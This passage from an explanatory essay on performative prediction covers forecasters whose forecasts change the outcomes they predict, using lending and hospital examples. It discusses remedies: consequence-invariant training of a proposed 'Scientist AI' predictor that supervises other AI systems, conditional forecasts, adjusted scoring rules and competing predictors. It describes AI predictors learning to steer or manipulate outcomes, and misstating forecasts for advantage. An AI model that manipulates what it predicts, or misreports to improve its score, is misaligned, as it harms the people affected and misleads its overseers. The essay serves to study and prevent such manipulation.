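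*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much of the change in outcomes comes from the objective. In its model, the next outcome rate is a weighted average of the forecast and the rate that would occur without it. If 70% of borrowers would default without the forecast's influence and the forecast has a weight of 0.2, a lender that refits to past data forecasts 70%, and 70% default. A lender that minimises performative risk forecasts 76.7%, which raises the default rate to 71.3%. With a weight of 0.45, the lender that minimises performative risk forecasts 100%, and the default rate rises to 83.5%.

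In this model, all of the harm comes from optimising for the predictor's own influence. In the main lending example, by contrast, retraining alone adds five points, because any forecast above 50% makes default more likely. Tsoy and colleagues also find that when people react against forecasts, as drivers do, refitting moves outcomes further than minimising performative risk does, so taking influence into account is not always the more harmful choice.

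### Removing the reward for steering

One remedy is to train a predictor as if its forecasts had no effect, which ordinary refitting already does in part. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when several forecasts would each come true if made, the starting point, rather than the score, determines which one the model reaches under such training.

Two papers develop the idea for Scientist AI, a proposed design in which a predictor with no goals of its own supervises other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) describes "consequence-invariant training", under which the predictor learns to estimate what the evidence supports. It can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not improve its training score. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), this means developers may not reward the predictor for its effects in the world or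 choose between saved versions of it by comparing their errors after deployment. The head office review of the 20 branches would break the rule on choosing between versions.

The same design treats the predictor's published forecasts as variables that somebody sets from outside. Only a separate layer weighs consequences, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The paper leaves open whether training might produce dangerous intermediate versions before it reaches an honest predictor.

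For a lender, the equivalent is to forecast default without regard to the forecast's effect and to set interest rates by a written rule that an evaluator could read. This removes the reward for reaching the harmful stable point, but a model that starts in the factory town still ends up at that point.

Forecasts for each possible decision deal with that problem better. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast always exists if the forecaster conditions on whatever the forecast acts through to affect the outcome, provided nothing else links the forecast to the outcome. The second lender would have to forecast 20% default at the low rate and 90% at the high rate. Both figures stay true however the lender uses them, and an evaluator who compares them can see that the high rate adds 70 percentage points of avoidable default. However, the lender must learn what happens at the rate it doesn't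 charge, and a forecaster with something to gain can misstate it, as in the case of the two treatments.

Changing the score can reduce that temptation. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between forecast and outcome rate and leaving out the unpredictability of the outcome. If n people get the same forecast f and a share p̂ of them have the outcome, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap is

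(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. The second lender's two stable forecasts then tie at zero on average, so the harmful one loses its advantage, but the score still doesn't favour the one that is better for borrowers. In the main lending example, the stable model has an expected score of zero and the performative optimum has 0.0044. Lower is better, so the lender no longer gains by exaggerating.

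The forecaster's payment has to include the outcome as well as accuracy. Boeken and colleagues show how to combine the two when the decision-maker knows that the options differ in value by more than some minimum. Suppose the hospital is sure that the recovery rates under treatments A and B differ by more than 20 percentage points. It pays the forecaster 1 for each recovery plus 0.2 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Honest forecasts earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, while the false forecast for A earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The hospital has to specify what it values, which is easy for recovery and harder for most other aims.

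Hudson's remedy avoids that requirement by making predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so none of them gains from making the world easier for all of them to predict. For each treatment, the doctors use the most optimistic forecast. If both predictors understate A, both score zero. One of them can then switch to the honest forecast of 50%, which leads the doctors to choose A. Its squared loss is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so it scores 0.09 and its rival scores −0.09. Hudson proves that the doctors choose the better treatment whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In experiments in a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and the training also removed manipulation that models had already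 learned.

Other adjustments achieve less. For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. No proper scoring rule can achieve this with three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no outcomes, the rules penalise the same error far more near some probabilities than near others, and they favour one of the extreme self-fulfilling forecasts over the others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

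### Models that nobody trained to steer

A sceptic can object that most of this concerns hypothetical forecasters, since organisations usually fit a model once, or refit it now and then to recent data, and neither procedure searches for the stable point with the best score. The evidence supports much of this objection. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, models trained by ordinary gradient methods did not use their opportunity to steer. An evaluator looking at a simple scoring model fitted to old records should start by thinking it very likely that nothing in its training selected for influence, and should check whether the choice among versions of the model did so before suspecting the model itself.

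That reply concerns the objective, but harm can occur without a harmful one. In the factory town, the lender fits its model once, to honest records, and forecasts that 55% will default. Because the forecast is above the cut-off, everybody pays the high rate and 90% default. The lender had no interest in steering borrowers, but its single fit caused 35 extra defaults per 100 borrowers. The evaluator can still catch the problem at this stage, because the forecast is 35 points too low. The first refit closes that gap, as it did for the radiotherapy centre.

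A model that nobody refits can also appear to improve while people lose out. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, study a system whose users stay or leave according to how accurate its predictions are for them. They prove that if the developers train the model once and never change it, its overall accuracy never falls, and in the long run only the group it served best at the start remains. Suppose that a model is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another group of the same size. Its accuracy starts at 80% and climbs towards 90% as the second group leaves, even though the model hasn't changed.

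In the states where Saig and Rosenfeld's system settles, every group still present gets equally accurate predictions. An evaluator checking for fairness who finds no difference in accuracy between groups should therefore ask whether some groups have already left. For a lender, that means comparing today's applicants with the people who applied before the model was deployed, or with the people who live in the area now, as well as comparing the remaining groups with one another.

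Motive still matters for assigning blame and penalties, and for predicting what an organisation will do next. But investigators who looked only for a motive would clear the lender in the factory town, whose staff just fitted a model to their own records and acted on it. Its borrowers would keep defaulting at 90% until someone offered a few of them the low rate.
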